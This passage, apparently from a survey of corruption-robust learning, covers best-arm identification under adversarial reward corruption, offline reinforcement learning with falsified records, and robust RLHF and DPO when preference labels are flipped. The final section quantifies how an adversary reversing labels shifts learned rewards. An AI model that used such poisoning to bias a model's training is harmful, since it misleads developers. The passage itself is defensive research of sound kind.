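Regret would not be a very informative measure for these algorithms. TD learning evaluates a given policy, so it makes no decisions to regret. In Maity and Mitra's version of Q-learning, a fixed behaviour policy collects all the data and never stops trying every action, so its regret grows in proportion to T even if the learner's estimates are perfect. The policy-gradient method changes its behaviour, but it starts training episodes from the reset distribution, where rewards may be quite different from those in normal use.

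If every entry of the estimated Q\* is within e of the true value, a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) in value. It loses nothing if the best action's Q\* value exceeds every other action's by more than 2e in each state, just as a bandit learner can still find the best arm when the gap exceeds the sum of the two biases.

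## Finding the best arm

When a learner only has to identify the best arm at the end, pulling bad arms along the way does no harm beyond taking time. If the adversary's total corruption is fixed, the learner can keep pulling until the false rewards have little effect, but more pulls do not reduce their effect when a constant fraction of the rewards is false.

### Outlasting a budget

A corruption budget of C can change the sum of the observed rewards by at most C. If two arms have n pulls each, the shifts in their averages therefore add up to at most C/n. Once n exceeds C/Δ, corruption alone cannot reverse the order of two arms with a gap of Δ. For C = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, this takes 10,000 pulls of each arm. After 20,000 pulls of each, at least half the gap remains, and detecting half a gap takes about four times as many pulls as detecting the whole gap. The budget therefore adds on the order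 of C/Δ pulls per arm but never makes the task impossible. Zhang and Wang's fair algorithms rely on the same effect, since the influence of a fixed total on the estimates shrinks like C/t after t rounds.

Pulling the arms at random times dilutes the corruption faster when there are many arms and the adversary has to act before the pull, because the corruption then shifts each arm's average by only about C/N over N rounds. With ten arms and the same C and Δ, 20,000 rounds are enough, or 2,000 pulls of each arm instead of 10,000.

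Corruption makes it hard for a fixed-confidence learner to know when to stop. Suppose the learner stops after about 2,000 rounds on clean data when the arms have means of 0.5 and 0.6. If the true means are 0.6 and 0.5, an adversary can swap the recorded means by using 0.1 units of budget per round. After 2,000 rounds and about 200 units, the learner stops and returns the wrong arm. Later uncorrupted rewards would have corrected the mistake, but the learner has stopped collecting them. A fixed-confidence guarantee against a total corruption budget C therefore needs a known bound on C, while an online learner can do without one because it never has to stop.

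Under Huber contamination, the number of false rewards grows in proportion to the number of pulls, so more pulls do not dilute them. At ε = 1/11, the two headlines look the same however many visits there are.

When the number of pulls T is set in advance, the learner cannot extend the run to outlast the adversary, so the effect of a corruption budget C depends on its size relative to T. A corruption budget of 10,000 can make two arms with a gap of 0.1 look identical throughout a run of 100,000 rounds, but it has little effect on averages over ten million. The natural measure of corruption is therefore the amount per step, C/T, in the fixed-budget setting and the contamination fraction ε in the fixed-confidence setting.

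### Effective gaps

Altschuler and colleagues study the fixed-confidence problem under contamination. The learner's target is the arm with the highest true median, and each reward distribution must not be too flat around its median. The unavoidable bias of an arm is then at most

U = B·m₂·ε/(2(1 − ε)),

where m₂ is the median distance of a reward from the arm's median, and B is a constant that grows with the flatness of the distribution. For rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1, m₂ is 0.5 and B is 4, so at ε = 0.1 the formula gives the bias of 0.11 found earlier. Against a malicious adversary, the bound rises to B·m₂·ε.

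In terms of medians, the effective gap of a bad arm is

(best median − U of the best arm) − (arm's median + U of the arm).

Suppose two kinds of university department have median salaries of 100,000 and 90,000 dollars, with the same spread as in the earlier salary survey. At ε = 0.1, a bias of about 2,800 dollars in each median reduces the effective gap from 10,000 dollars to about 4,400. A malicious adversary can shift each median by about 5,100 dollars, which is enough to hide the whole difference, so no survey could reveal which kind of department pays better.

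Altschuler and colleagues adapt successive elimination to find the best arm. The learner first pulls every arm often enough that false rewards are very unlikely to dominate its sample. Then, in each round, it pulls every surviving arm again, recomputes the medians from all the data so far, and drops any arm whose median is more than 2r below the highest. The allowance for random error, r, shrinks as the sample grows.

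The elimination rule does not use U, but the proof widens the radius of each arm's interval from r to U + r. As long as every median falls within its widened interval and all effective gaps are positive, the best arm's median is never more than 2r below another arm's, so the best arm survives. The algorithm eliminates a bad arm once r is less than a quarter of that arm's effective gap.

If the rule leaves out U, the learner can find the best arm whenever the gap exceeds the sum of the two biases, but it gets no warning when the gap is smaller. The adversary can then make the wrong arm look better, and the learner will name it with full confidence. A more cautious rule would avoid this mistake by adding U to the intervals and stopping only when the widened intervals separate. However, it might never stop, because the adversary can reduce the recorded gap by the sum of the biases, and the learner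 then subtracts that sum again. With equal biases, the cautious rule is sure to stop only if the true gap exceeds 4U, which is about 11,200 dollars for the salaries, so the survey might never end.

The number of pulls is of order

(sum over bad arms of 1/(effective gap)² + N) × log(K/(δ × effective gap)),

where N, which the sum also counts once for each bad arm, comes from the compulsory pulls at the start. N depends on ε and on how far from the median the distributions are known to be well behaved. At ε = 0.1, if they are well behaved between the 25th and 75th percentiles, N is about 53. In the salary survey, contamination shrinks the gap from 10,000 to 4,400 dollars, so the learner needs about five times as many answers.

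Altschuler and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible. For any set of effective gaps below 1/3 and any ε below 1/15, there is a problem with those effective gaps on which every reliable algorithm needs at least order log(1/δ)/(effective gap)² pulls for each bad arm. They start with a problem known to be hard on clean data and construct true and false rewards whose mixture reproduces it. An algorithm that needed fewer pulls on the contaminated problem would also need fewer on the clean one, which earlier lower bounds rule out.

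Some algorithms that beat successive elimination on clean data do not work well on contaminated data. Median Elimination, for example, discards half of the arms at each stage and may discard the best one, provided that another almost as good survives. On clean data, these small losses add up to a small total. Under contamination, an arm can replace one that is better by up to 2U without the learner noticing, and this can happen again at the next stage. If U is 2,800 dollars, three such replacements could cost 16,800 dollars. Successive elimination avoids this problem by keeping the best arm until the end.

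The learner needs an upper bound on ε, but not its exact value. It can compute the median without knowing ε, but the usual confidence interval around the median depends on ε. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* constructs intervals for an unknown contamination fraction and finds that the best possible length depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Deciding when to stop is therefore harder than only producing an estimate.

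### The best mean

The median is not useful for clicks, and the flatness assumption excludes all rewards that take only a few values. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues, 2021) returns to the usual goal of finding the arm with the highest mean. It assumes sub-Gaussian rewards with a known scale σ and an oblivious adversary, and estimates each arm's mean with a trimmed mean. The bias is of order σε√log(1/ε), the best possible for sub-Gaussian rewards.

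The lemma trims a fraction ε/2 from each end. That is too little if all the false values lie on the same side, because about half of them survive and can be arbitrarily large. Trimming slightly more than ε from each end solves this without changing the order of the bias.

One of their two algorithms is successive elimination with the trimmed mean in place of the median. The other focuses on the arm with the highest estimate (the leader) and the arm whose confidence interval overlaps most with the leader's. It pulls whichever of the two has the wider interval and stops when no other arm's interval overlaps with the leader's. It also ensures that every arm has at least √t pulls by round t.

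As the permitted failure rate δ goes to zero, the expected number of pulls for this second algorithm is at most log(1/δ) times the larger of

8K/ε² and a constant × (sum over arms of σ²/(effective gap)²),

where the best arm enters the sum with the second-best arm's effective gap. The second quantity matches their lower bound up to a constant. The first comes from compulsory pulls and has the odd feature of growing as contamination falls. With four arms, it is 3,200 at ε = 0.1 and 320,000 at ε = 0.01. Since ε only has to be an upper bound, a learner can enter a larger value to shorten this phase, at the price of a larger bias.

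Mukherjee and colleagues tested the algorithms at ε = 0.1 on four arms with normal rewards and means of 2.5, 2.3, 2 and 0.6. They also used ratings from the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest and data on drug compounds that inhibit certain proteins. The gap-based algorithm needed the fewest pulls in all three cases, but it used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. With the theorem's intervals, elimination was faster. On the normal rewards, elimination by medians slightly outperformed elimination by trimmed means, as expected from the median's smaller bias there.

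### Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking

Zhong and colleagues work with a corruption budget C and a fixed number of pulls T. In their example, a company can afford 1,000 tests to choose among ten vaccine designs, but some test subjects do not meet the trial's criteria and so give misleading results. Longer trials include more such subjects, so C grows with T.

Their algorithm, Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking or PSS(u), does not need to know C. The user picks a number u above 1 and up to K, which sets how fast the algorithm discards arms. It then proceeds as follows:

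1. Divide the T rounds into M = ⌈log_u K⌉ phases of equal length N, where the brackets mean rounding up.
2. In every round of a phase, pull one of the surviving arms, chosen uniformly at random.
3. At the end of the phase, divide each arm's total reward in that phase by its expected number of pulls.
4. Keep the best 1/u or so of the arms, discard the phase's data and start the next phase.
5. Name the arm that survives the last phase.

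With 32 arms, 2,000 rounds and u = 2, there are five phases of 400 rounds, with 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 arms. The expected number of pulls per arm rises from 12.5 in the first phase to 200 in the last.

The random choice of arms works as in BARBAR. If the adversary uses C_m of its budget in a phase, each arm's average is wrong by at most 2C_m/N plus random error. Suppose that the best arm drops out while an arm with gap Δ survives. Their two averages must have changed places, so the errors add up to at least Δ. With enough pulls, random error accounts for at most half of this, and corruption for at most 4C_m/N. Hence Δ is at most 8C_m/N. Since N is about T/M and C_m is at most C, the arm that the algorithm names is, with high probability, worse than the best by at most

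8C⌈log_u K⌉/T.

If this is smaller than the gap between the best two arms, the algorithm finds the best arm. The condition is

C/T < Δ/(8⌈log_u K⌉).

For two arms, u = 2 and Δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.0125. The budget of 10,000 over a million rounds gives C/T = 0.01, which is below the threshold, and the theorem bounds the probability of choosing the wrong arm at about two in 100 billion. The same budget can force an online learner to incur regret of 5,000, but a learner that chooses an arm only at the end has enough genuine data to outweigh the false rewards. The proof's constants are large, however, and for these two arms the bound on the failure probability doesn't fall below 1 until T reaches about 53,000.

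A larger u means fewer and longer phases, which raises the threshold. At u = K there is a single phase, and the threshold is Δ/8 for any number of arms. A smaller u helps when most arms are clearly bad, because the algorithm can discard them early and use later phases for the few that are hard to separate. If all bad arms have the same gap, this advantage disappears.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every algorithm. The adversary lowers only the best arm's rewards, using 2Δ of corruption per round, until that arm's recorded mean is Δ below the second-best arm's. The learner cannot distinguish the corrupted problem from a clean one in which the second arm is the best, so in one of the two cases it fails with probability close to 1/2. Reliable identification is therefore impossible once C/T exceeds 2Δ, or 0.2 in the example with a gap of 0.1.

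This leaves a factor of 16 between 0.0125 and 0.2. Moving both arms to their midpoint, as in the earlier million-round example, requires only Δ/2 of corruption per round. Identification therefore fails at a C/T slightly above Δ/2, which is a quarter of the published limit.

### What random pulls gain

Sequential Halving, a standard algorithm for clean data, follows the same plan as PSS(2) but pulls the surviving arms on a fixed schedule. An adversary that knows the schedule can attack the best arm only in the rounds when the learner pulls it. In the first phase these make up one round in K. Lowering the arm's recorded mean by 2Δ in that phase takes a total of about

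2ΔT/(K log₂K),

after which Sequential Halving discards the best arm with probability at least 1/2 in a long enough run. The same attack on PSS(2) would mostly alter rewards that nobody sees.

The tolerable corruption per step is thus of order Δ/log K for PSS(2) and Δ/(K log K) for Sequential Halving, which differ by a factor of K. Because of the constants in the proofs, the level that PSS(2) provably withstands is only K/16 times the level that provably breaks Sequential Halving, or 2 times with 32 arms and 64 times with 1,024. Wang and colleagues find the same factor of K for regret, where an adversary that sees each pull before acting can do K times as much damage with the same budget.

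In their main simulations, Zhong and colleagues used 32 arms, 2,000 rounds and 100 trials per setting. Thirty arms had the same low mean, and another had a mean one third of the way down from the best arm's mean to that low mean. They set the corruption budgets to 1.5 or 1.9 times the value from the formula for breaking Sequential Halving. The last three columns show how often each method found the best arm. The uniform schedule pulls every arm equally often in a fixed order.

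| Best mean | Mean of 30 arms | Budget C | PSS(2) | Sequential Halving | Uniform schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 76% | 42% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.75 | 91% | 64% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 74% | 51% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 72% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.75 | 83% | 64% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 60% | 40% | 12% |

PSS(2) did best in every setting. All six budgets are below its threshold, but it still failed in 9% to 40% of trials, because 2,000 rounds are few for 32 arms and random error alone can eliminate the best arm. The results for the uniform schedule are hard to reconcile with the stated budgets. Rewards are 0 or 1, so these budgets allow at most four false rewards. The schedule pulls each arm about 62 times, and in the settings where the budget allows four false rewards, four are too few to cancel the best arm's lead.

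The difference became clearer in longer runs. These used 32 arms and a corruption per step of Δ/8, five times the level that the theorem covers for PSS(2). As T grew, PSS(2)'s success rate approached 100%, while Sequential Halving's stayed below 20% and seemed to fall towards zero.

### Arbitrary rewards and the missing factor

Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the smallest achievable loss does not depend on the number of arms. A result on a different problem supports this. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that may not follow any distribution. An adversary may fix them all in advance, and the best arm is the one with the highest total over the T rounds. No reward is falsified in this model, so it has no corruption budget.

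For such rewards, pulling arms uniformly at random is about as good as any method in the worst case. If the best arm's total exceeds every other by at least gT, the probability of naming the wrong arm is at most

K·exp(−3Tg²/(28K)).

With a corruption budget, each arm's recorded total differs from its true total by at most C, so apart from random variation, the best arm keeps a recorded lead of at least Δ − 2C/T per round. If C/T is below Δ/2, this lead is positive, and uniform random pulls find the best arm in a long enough run, however many arms there are. When C/T reaches Δ/2, the adversary can make the best two arms identical. Against an adversary that fixes its changes in advance, the threshold for a gap of 0.1 is therefore 0.05, well inside the range from 0.0125 to 0.2. With two arms, a million rounds and a budget of 40,000, the recorded lead is about 0.02 and the failure probability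 is around one in a billion.

Uniform pulling is wasteful on clean data, where a learner could soon drop the worst arms. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that no learner can be optimal for both genuine and arbitrary rewards. Their proof uses an arm that looks bad early on and is slightly better than all others afterwards. If the rewards are genuine and the arm was good all along, it is the best arm. If an adversary chose the rewards and the arm really was bad at first, its total may still fall short of the leader's. The learner can tell these cases apart only by its early pulls of that arm, and it has few of them if it quickly focused on the leaders.

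The loss can be substantial. In one example, 100 arms have gaps that grow with the square root of their rank. The number of rounds needed scales with a quantity that is 3,200 for a learner that can rely on genuine rewards, about 22,600 for one that must also withstand arbitrary rewards, and 160,000 for one that pulls every arm equally often.

The P1 algorithm achieves the middle figure up to logarithmic factors. It ranks the arms by estimated total reward and pulls the kth-ranked arm with probability proportional to 1/k. With 100 arms, the top-ranked arm gets about 19% of the pulls and the last gets 0.19%, compared with 1% each under uniform play. P1 never eliminates an arm, so it can still detect if a bad arm improves.

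These results date from 2018, and the 2026 version corrects the proof of the impossibility theorem. *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits with Robustness to Non-stationarity* (2023) extends the approach to linear bandits. In its experiments, the new algorithms roughly matched specialised methods when rewards were stationary and beat simple fixed designs when they were not. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (2026) adds a lower bound for that setting that depends on the set of arms.

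## Learning from a corrupted dataset

An offline learner receives N records that someone else collected and computes one policy from them. Unlike a learner that has to name the best arm, it cannot choose what to sample next. If some of a hospital's records are false, for example, the learner cannot collect more genuine ones to outweigh them.

Regret adds up over rounds, but suboptimality is the loss of one policy in one episode. It is therefore natural to compare suboptimality with the amount of corruption per record, so the number of false records matters only relative to the size of the dataset. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues use replacement contamination, which lets the adversary rewrite a fraction ε of the records and choose which ones.

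### The rarest state-action pair

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 records, or 2%, concern one state-action pair, here one treatment for one kind of patient. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can rewrite 100 records. If all 100 belong to this pair, half of the pair's records are false, and their average reward can move by 0.5. More generally, the average for a pair with a share ν of the data can move by up to ε/ν.

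Spreading the data evenly does not solve the problem. With S states and A actions, some pair still has at most 1/(SA) of the data, so the adversary can move its average by SAε. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality below order

dHε,

where H is the horizon and d is the number of features, which equals SA for a table. More data does not help.

The proof compares two worlds. For example, suppose both have ten states, four actions and ten steps, and ε = 0.01, so that SAε = 0.4. In world A, one state-action pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, and every other pair gives 0. World B is the same, except that the rarest pair in the data gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. That pair has at most about N/40 records, and about 40% of them, or at most N/100, show a reward of 1. The adversary may rewrite N/100 records, so it changes all of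 these rewards to 0. By chance there may be more than N/100 of them, but with probability at least 1/4 the adversary can erase them all, and the dataset then looks exactly like an uncorrupted one from world A.

The learner loses 0.2 per step in either world if it uses the wrong pair. Since it cannot tell the worlds apart, it loses at least 0.1 per step in one of them, even if it chooses at random. The states form a tree with four levels, which leaves at least six steps for collecting rewards once the learner has reached the right place. It therefore loses at least 0.6 per episode. For other values of S, A, ε and H, the loss is SAε/4 per step over a number of steps proportional to H.

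The argument requires a pair that the learner can use repeatedly, but the rarest pair might move the learner to another state. Choosing the rarest pair among those that lead back to the same state avoids this problem. At least half of the pairs in the tree do so, so the bound changes by at most a factor of two.

The lower bound holds even if the adversary falsifies only rewards, and even if it knows only how the data are distributed over the pairs, not the records. It also holds if the learner can choose this distribution in advance. Once the number of pairs d reaches 1/ε, which is 100 when ε = 0.01, the adversary can rewrite every record of some pair.

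In robust statistics, by contrast, the best possible error in estimating a mean does not grow with the number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of averages an offline learner has to estimate. It needs a separate one for each pair, all from the same pool of data, and the adversary can aim all its false records at one of them.

Random contamination would prevent this if it affected only rewards, because about 1% of each pair's rewards would then be false. It would not if false records could also contain any state and action. In the example, where the pair has 2% of the data, an adversary that controlled a random 1% of all records could make them all about this pair, and a third of the pair's records would then be false.

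### Robust value iteration

Value iteration works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each record, the learner adds the reward to the estimated value of the next state, then fits these sums as a linear function of the features. The fit estimates the value of every action in every state. A state's estimated value is the highest value among its actions, and the learner uses it when repeating the calculation for the previous step.

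Zhang and colleagues replace the ordinary least-squares fit with a robust regression method from the statistics literature. They also randomly split the dataset into H parts and use a different part for each step. The estimated next-state values therefore do not depend on the records in the current fit, which simplifies the proof and improves the bound's dependence on d.

The guarantee depends on coverage. Under full coverage, the data contain some information about every direction in the space of features, and a number ξ measures how much there is in the worst direction. For a table, ξ is the share of the rarest pair. With a large enough dataset, the suboptimality is then at most of order

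(σ + H)H²ε/ξ,

where σ is the scale of the noise in the rewards. This is linear in ε. When the data cover all directions about equally, ξ is about 1/d and the error is of order dH³ε, which matches the lower bound except for a factor of H². One of the two extra factors of H looks avoidable, since a random split leaves each part with a false share close to ε.

The factors of H make a large practical difference. With 40 evenly covered pairs, ten steps and little noise, the upper bound is about 40,000ε, ignoring constants. It falls below 10, the largest possible loss, only when ε is below 0.00025. At ε = 0.00025, the lower-bound construction forces a loss of only 0.015.

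Hospital records are unlikely to have full coverage, because doctors rarely give treatments they expect to fail. Partial coverage only requires the data to represent what one good policy would do. The relative condition number κ again measures how well the data represent that policy. In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio of how often the policy uses a state-action pair to that pair's share of the data.

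The learner now needs pessimism. Value iteration looks for the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick pairs whose few records happen to be misleadingly good, or that an adversary has made look good. To prevent this, the learner subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is larger for pairs with fewer records. For a table, the part that allows for corruption is of order

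H√(ε/ν),

where ν is again the pair's share of the data. In a one-step problem with ν = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.71, somewhat more than the 0.5 by which the adversary can actually shift the average.

An earlier penalty, which Lykouris and colleagues used in their online algorithm, is of order Hε/ν in the tabular case. It gives exactly 0.5 here, but it becomes far too large when some direction in the feature space has hardly any data. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the new penalty in a simulation with a million records, three features and ε = 0.01. The earlier penalty closely followed the worst possible error while coverage was good, then rose steeply as coverage got worse. The new one was looser under good coverage but stayed bounded. They also note that using the new penalty in the online algorithm would raise the number of corrupted episodes it tolerates in linear problems from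 order T^(1/4) to order √T.

With this penalty, the returned policy loses at most twice the sum of the penalties that the comparison policy would meet during an episode. For a large dataset, this is of order

H²d√(κε)

when the noise is small. The comparison policy does not have to be the best one. If the hospital never tried the best treatment, the learner cannot discover it, but the returned policy still competes with every policy that the data cover.

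The error is now of order √ε, while the lower bound is linear in ε. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to their penalty, which their simulation shows is larger than necessary.

### When the learner does not know ε

Under full coverage, the algorithm needs no information about ε if the regression method doesn't. Under partial coverage, it uses ε to set the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove, using only two arms, that some information about ε is necessary in this case.

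Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records about two treatments. Treatment 1 has 200 records and a recorded success rate of 75%. Treatment 2 has 9,800 records and a success rate of 50%. If the data are clean, treatment 1 is better by 25 percentage points. But the same records could also result from an adversary with ε = 0.01 changing 100 of treatment 1's failures into successes. In that case, treatment 1's true success rate would be 25%, and it would be worse than treatment 2 by 25 percentage points.

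An algorithm whose loss on clean data shrinks to zero as the dataset grows has to choose treatment 1, because the data may be clean. If the data are corrupted, it loses 0.25, and a larger dataset with the same proportions would not reduce that loss. If treatment 1 makes up only 1% of the records, the loss rises to 0.5, because the adversary can make a treatment that always fails look like one that always works. By the theorem, for any ε up to 1/2 and any such algorithm, there is a problem on which the algorithm loses at least 0.5 with probability at least 1/4.

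An algorithm that knows ε can do better on the falsified data. It subtracts a large penalty from the estimated value of treatment 1, which has few records, and chooses treatment 2. If the records are falsified, this choice is correct, and the loss is guaranteed to be small because 98% of the data concern treatment 2. If the records are genuine, the algorithm loses 0.25, which is within its guarantee because the data cover treatment 1 poorly. No algorithm can choose correctly in both cases, but a learner that knows ε may be 0.01 can tell that it must choose correctly in the falsified case.

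The ambiguity remains under full coverage, but the guarantee becomes weak enough to allow the error it causes. The rarest treatment has 2% of the data, so the permitted error is of order ε/ξ = 0.5. An algorithm that treats the records as correct and loses 0.25 stays within that limit.

An online learner could try treatment 1 more often. If it gave each treatment to half the patients, false records making up 1% of the total could move either success rate by only about two percentage points. This is why the robust policy-gradient method could work without a value for ε, given a way to start episodes from useful states. An offline learner needs another source for a bound on ε, such as checking a random sample of the records against the original notes. The bound need not be precise, because the penalty for corruption grows with √ε, so a bound that is four times too high roughly doubles the penalty.

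### A total for the dataset

Corruption in an offline dataset can also be measured as a total. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the cumulative corruption, ζ, over a dataset of n episodes. During data collection, the adversary can change the reward and the next state after each action, before the data collector sees them.

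Like Wei and colleagues, Ye and colleagues measure an attack by how far each change shifts the expected reward plus the value of the next state. They add up these shifts over all steps and episodes. Comparing whole episodes would not be useful, because a false next state changes the rest of the episode, as it does online.

Ye and colleagues' algorithm, like the one for linear bandits with corrupted rewards, gives less weight to records about unfamiliar actions. An online learner can set each record's weight when it arrives, using only earlier records, but offline, how unfamiliar a record is depends on the weights of all the others. The algorithm therefore starts with equal weights and recomputes them until none changes by more than a factor of two. They prove that these approximate weights are good enough.

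The weights improve the rate. In an ordinary least-squares fit, corruption can raise the total squared error by order ζ, so the typical error per record is of order √(ζ/n). With weights, the corresponding term is of order ζ/n. When ζ/n is 0.01, that is the difference between 0.1 and 0.01, before other factors. For linear problems with well-spread data, the suboptimality is at most of order

Hd^(3/2)/√n + dζ/n,

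up to logarithms, if the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order dζ/n, by adapting the argument about the rarest pair.

The corruption term has the same form as the lower bound for a contamination fraction, with the rate ζ/n in place of the fraction. In a one-step problem where the adversary changes a fraction ε of the rewards by 1 each, ζ = εn, so dζ/n = dε. For longer episodes, the powers of H depend on whether rewards are scaled by step or by episode.

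Ye and colleagues contrast their linear rate with the √ε rate of Zhang and colleagues, but the two rates are not fully comparable. Ye and colleagues obtain dζ/n by assuming that the data explore every direction well, and under that assumption Zhang and colleagues also have a linear rate. With partial coverage, the bound of Ye and colleagues contains a coverage measure that depends on the weights, and so indirectly on ζ.

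The total amount of corruption is a more useful measure than the contamination fraction when there are many small errors. Suppose a badly calibrated instrument raises every recorded reward by 0.01. The contamination fraction is 1, so a method that tolerates only a fraction of false records has no guarantee. The total over n records is 0.01n, which adds only about 0.01d to the error bound in a one-step problem. The effect of a fixed total also vanishes as the dataset grows, and even a total of order √n leaves the error at the same order as with clean data.

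The algorithm needs ζ to set the weights. When ζ is unknown, Ye and colleagues suggest planning for a total of about √n, as for linear bandits, but in their experiments they tuned the setting instead. They used neural networks to control three simulated robots and measured unfamiliarity by the disagreement among ten networks. Averaged over four kinds of attack on each robot's data, the weighted method had a return of 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method without weights. About two thirds of that improvement came from one robot, and the results varied widely between runs.

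### More features than records

When d is large, the lower bound of order dHε is also large, and upper bounds that require far more records than features are hard to apply. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and the learner does not know which. The adversary inspects the data and rewrites up to εN of the N episodes.

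With full coverage, robust value iteration still works if the regression method looks for a fit that uses few features. For a large dataset, the error is of order

H³s√ε/ξ.

The new bound does not depend on the number of features, which enters only logarithmically in the number of episodes needed, but its rate has worsened from ε to √ε. Tran and colleagues suspect that this is a weakness of the regression method, which they chose because it runs quickly. In their scaling, the earlier bound is of order √d·ε/ξ, ignoring powers of H. With 10,000 features, of which five matter, the new bound is smaller only when ε is above 0.0025. The earlier bound also requires more records than features, so it does not apply to many sparse problems.

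Partial coverage causes a more serious difficulty. Value iteration picks the actions with the highest estimated values, so it tends to favor states where an estimate is too high. To prevent this, the penalty has to be large enough for every state and action. A learner that does not know which features matter has to allow for the worst set of 2s features separately for each state and action. Tran and colleagues show that these worst cases can add up to a penalty so large that the bound becomes useless, even on clean data.

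They use an actor-critic method instead. One part of the algorithm, the actor, proposes a policy. The other part, the critic, finds the lowest value that this policy could have at the start of an episode, given the data. The policy is fixed before the critic starts, so it cannot favour the critic's mistakes. The critic needs to be pessimistic only about that one number, and not about every state and action. The error is then of order

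H³√(κsε).

The regression that gives this rate has to search through possible sets of features, which would take far too long in a large problem. A faster regression method gives only ε^(1/4) instead of √ε. Even with this method, the critic has to solve a problem with a limit on the number of features, and Tran and colleagues know of no fast way to solve such problems in general.

### Preferences instead of rewards

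Developers often train language models on a fixed dataset of human preferences. Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the response a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward function to these comparisons, then trains the model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the separate reward function and adjusts the model's probabilities to fit the comparisons.

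Both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response 1 to response 0 with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)),

where r₁ and r₀ are the true rewards of the two responses. A false label can only reverse a preference, so there are no outliers of unlimited size. But the effect on the estimated reward depends on how clear the preference is. If two responses are equally good, an adversary that reverses 1% of the labels, all in favour of the same response, moves that response's share from 50% to 51% and the estimated difference in reward from 0 to about 0.04. If the true difference is 5, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time. Reversing 1% of the labels in favour of the worse one lowers this to 98.3%, and the estimated difference falls from 5 to 4.08. Error bounds for preference data therefore tend to contain a factor that grows exponentially with the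 range of the rewards.

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2026, revised from a 2024 paper), Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues allow the most powerful attack on such data. The adversary inspects the dataset and rewrites up to a fraction ε of the comparisons, including the labels and the behaviour that people compared. They call this Huber contamination, but it is replacement contamination. Their method first fits a reward function to the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that agree with it best. It then considers all reward functions that fit almost as well and looks for a policy that does well even under an unfavourable one.

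With full coverage, the error is of order

ε·exp(√log(1/ε)),

apart from other factors. This is nearly linear for extremely small ε, but at ε = 0.01 it is 0.086, hardly better than √ε. With partial coverage, the rate falls to ε^(1/4). To find the unfavourable reward function, the algorithm needs to know how the best achievable value changes with the rewards. It uses the robust value iteration of Zhang and colleagues, which returns a value with an error of order √ε but no slope. The algorithm has to estimate the slope from differences between nearby values, and this magnifies the error. Under another coverage condition, which is neither stronger nor weaker in general, Mandal and colleagues give a method that also returns the slope, and the rate improves to √ε.

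The rates are better when the adversary can change only labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* by Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) lets an adversary inspect the comparisons and choose the labels of up to a fraction ε of them. For RLHF with a linear reward function and a single response to each prompt, the error is of order ε/ξ with full coverage and √ε with partial coverage. Zhou and colleagues describe √ε as the best known rate under partial coverage even for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees rewards. They also prove a √ε rate for DPO, but only if the data cover every policy the model could represent. DPO needs this broader coverage because it does not use pessimism to avoid responses with little data.

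They found a mistake in the earlier version of Mandal and colleagues' paper, where the bound for full coverage lacked the exponential factor. The 2026 version has such a factor.

Some systems protect people's privacy by flipping each label with a known probability before storing it. If the probability is 25%, a response that 80% of people prefer appears to be preferred by 65%. The learner can correct for this by doubling the recorded share's distance from 50%. If an adversary then falsifies 1% of the stored labels, the recorded share can move by one percentage point, and the correction doubles this error to two points. If the adversary instead acts before the flipping, the flipping halves the error and the correction restores it to one point. The bounds of Zhou and colleagues show the same difference, so it is especially important to protect the labels after the privacy noise is added.

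In *Square χPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply genuine Huber contamination to the labels. Their result does not require a linear reward function, and the data need to cover only one good policy. They modify a pessimistic variant of DPO by replacing its logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit. If a model gives a preference a probability of 0.999 and the label is the opposite, the logarithmic loss is 6.9, and it grows further as the model becomes more confident. Square χPO instead uses the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is never more than 1. A fraction ε of false labels can therefore change the average loss by at most ε, which leads to an error of order √ε.

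This rate is probably not the best possible. Coin flips that ignore the true label can shift each preference probability by at most ε. With unlimited data, the least-squares fit is at least as close to the shifted probabilities as the true probabilities are. Its typical distance from the true probabilities is therefore at most 2ε. Zhou and colleagues also expect that the dependence on the contamination fraction can be improved.

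*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) models corruption with an unknown noise term rather than a contamination fraction. The term is added to the difference in reward between the two responses in each comparison. If the true difference is 2, people prefer the better response 88% of the time, but a noise term of −4 lowers this to 12%. The method, DPO-COV, estimates the noise terms together with the policy and penalizes each unit of noise by λ, so that most of the estimated terms are zero.

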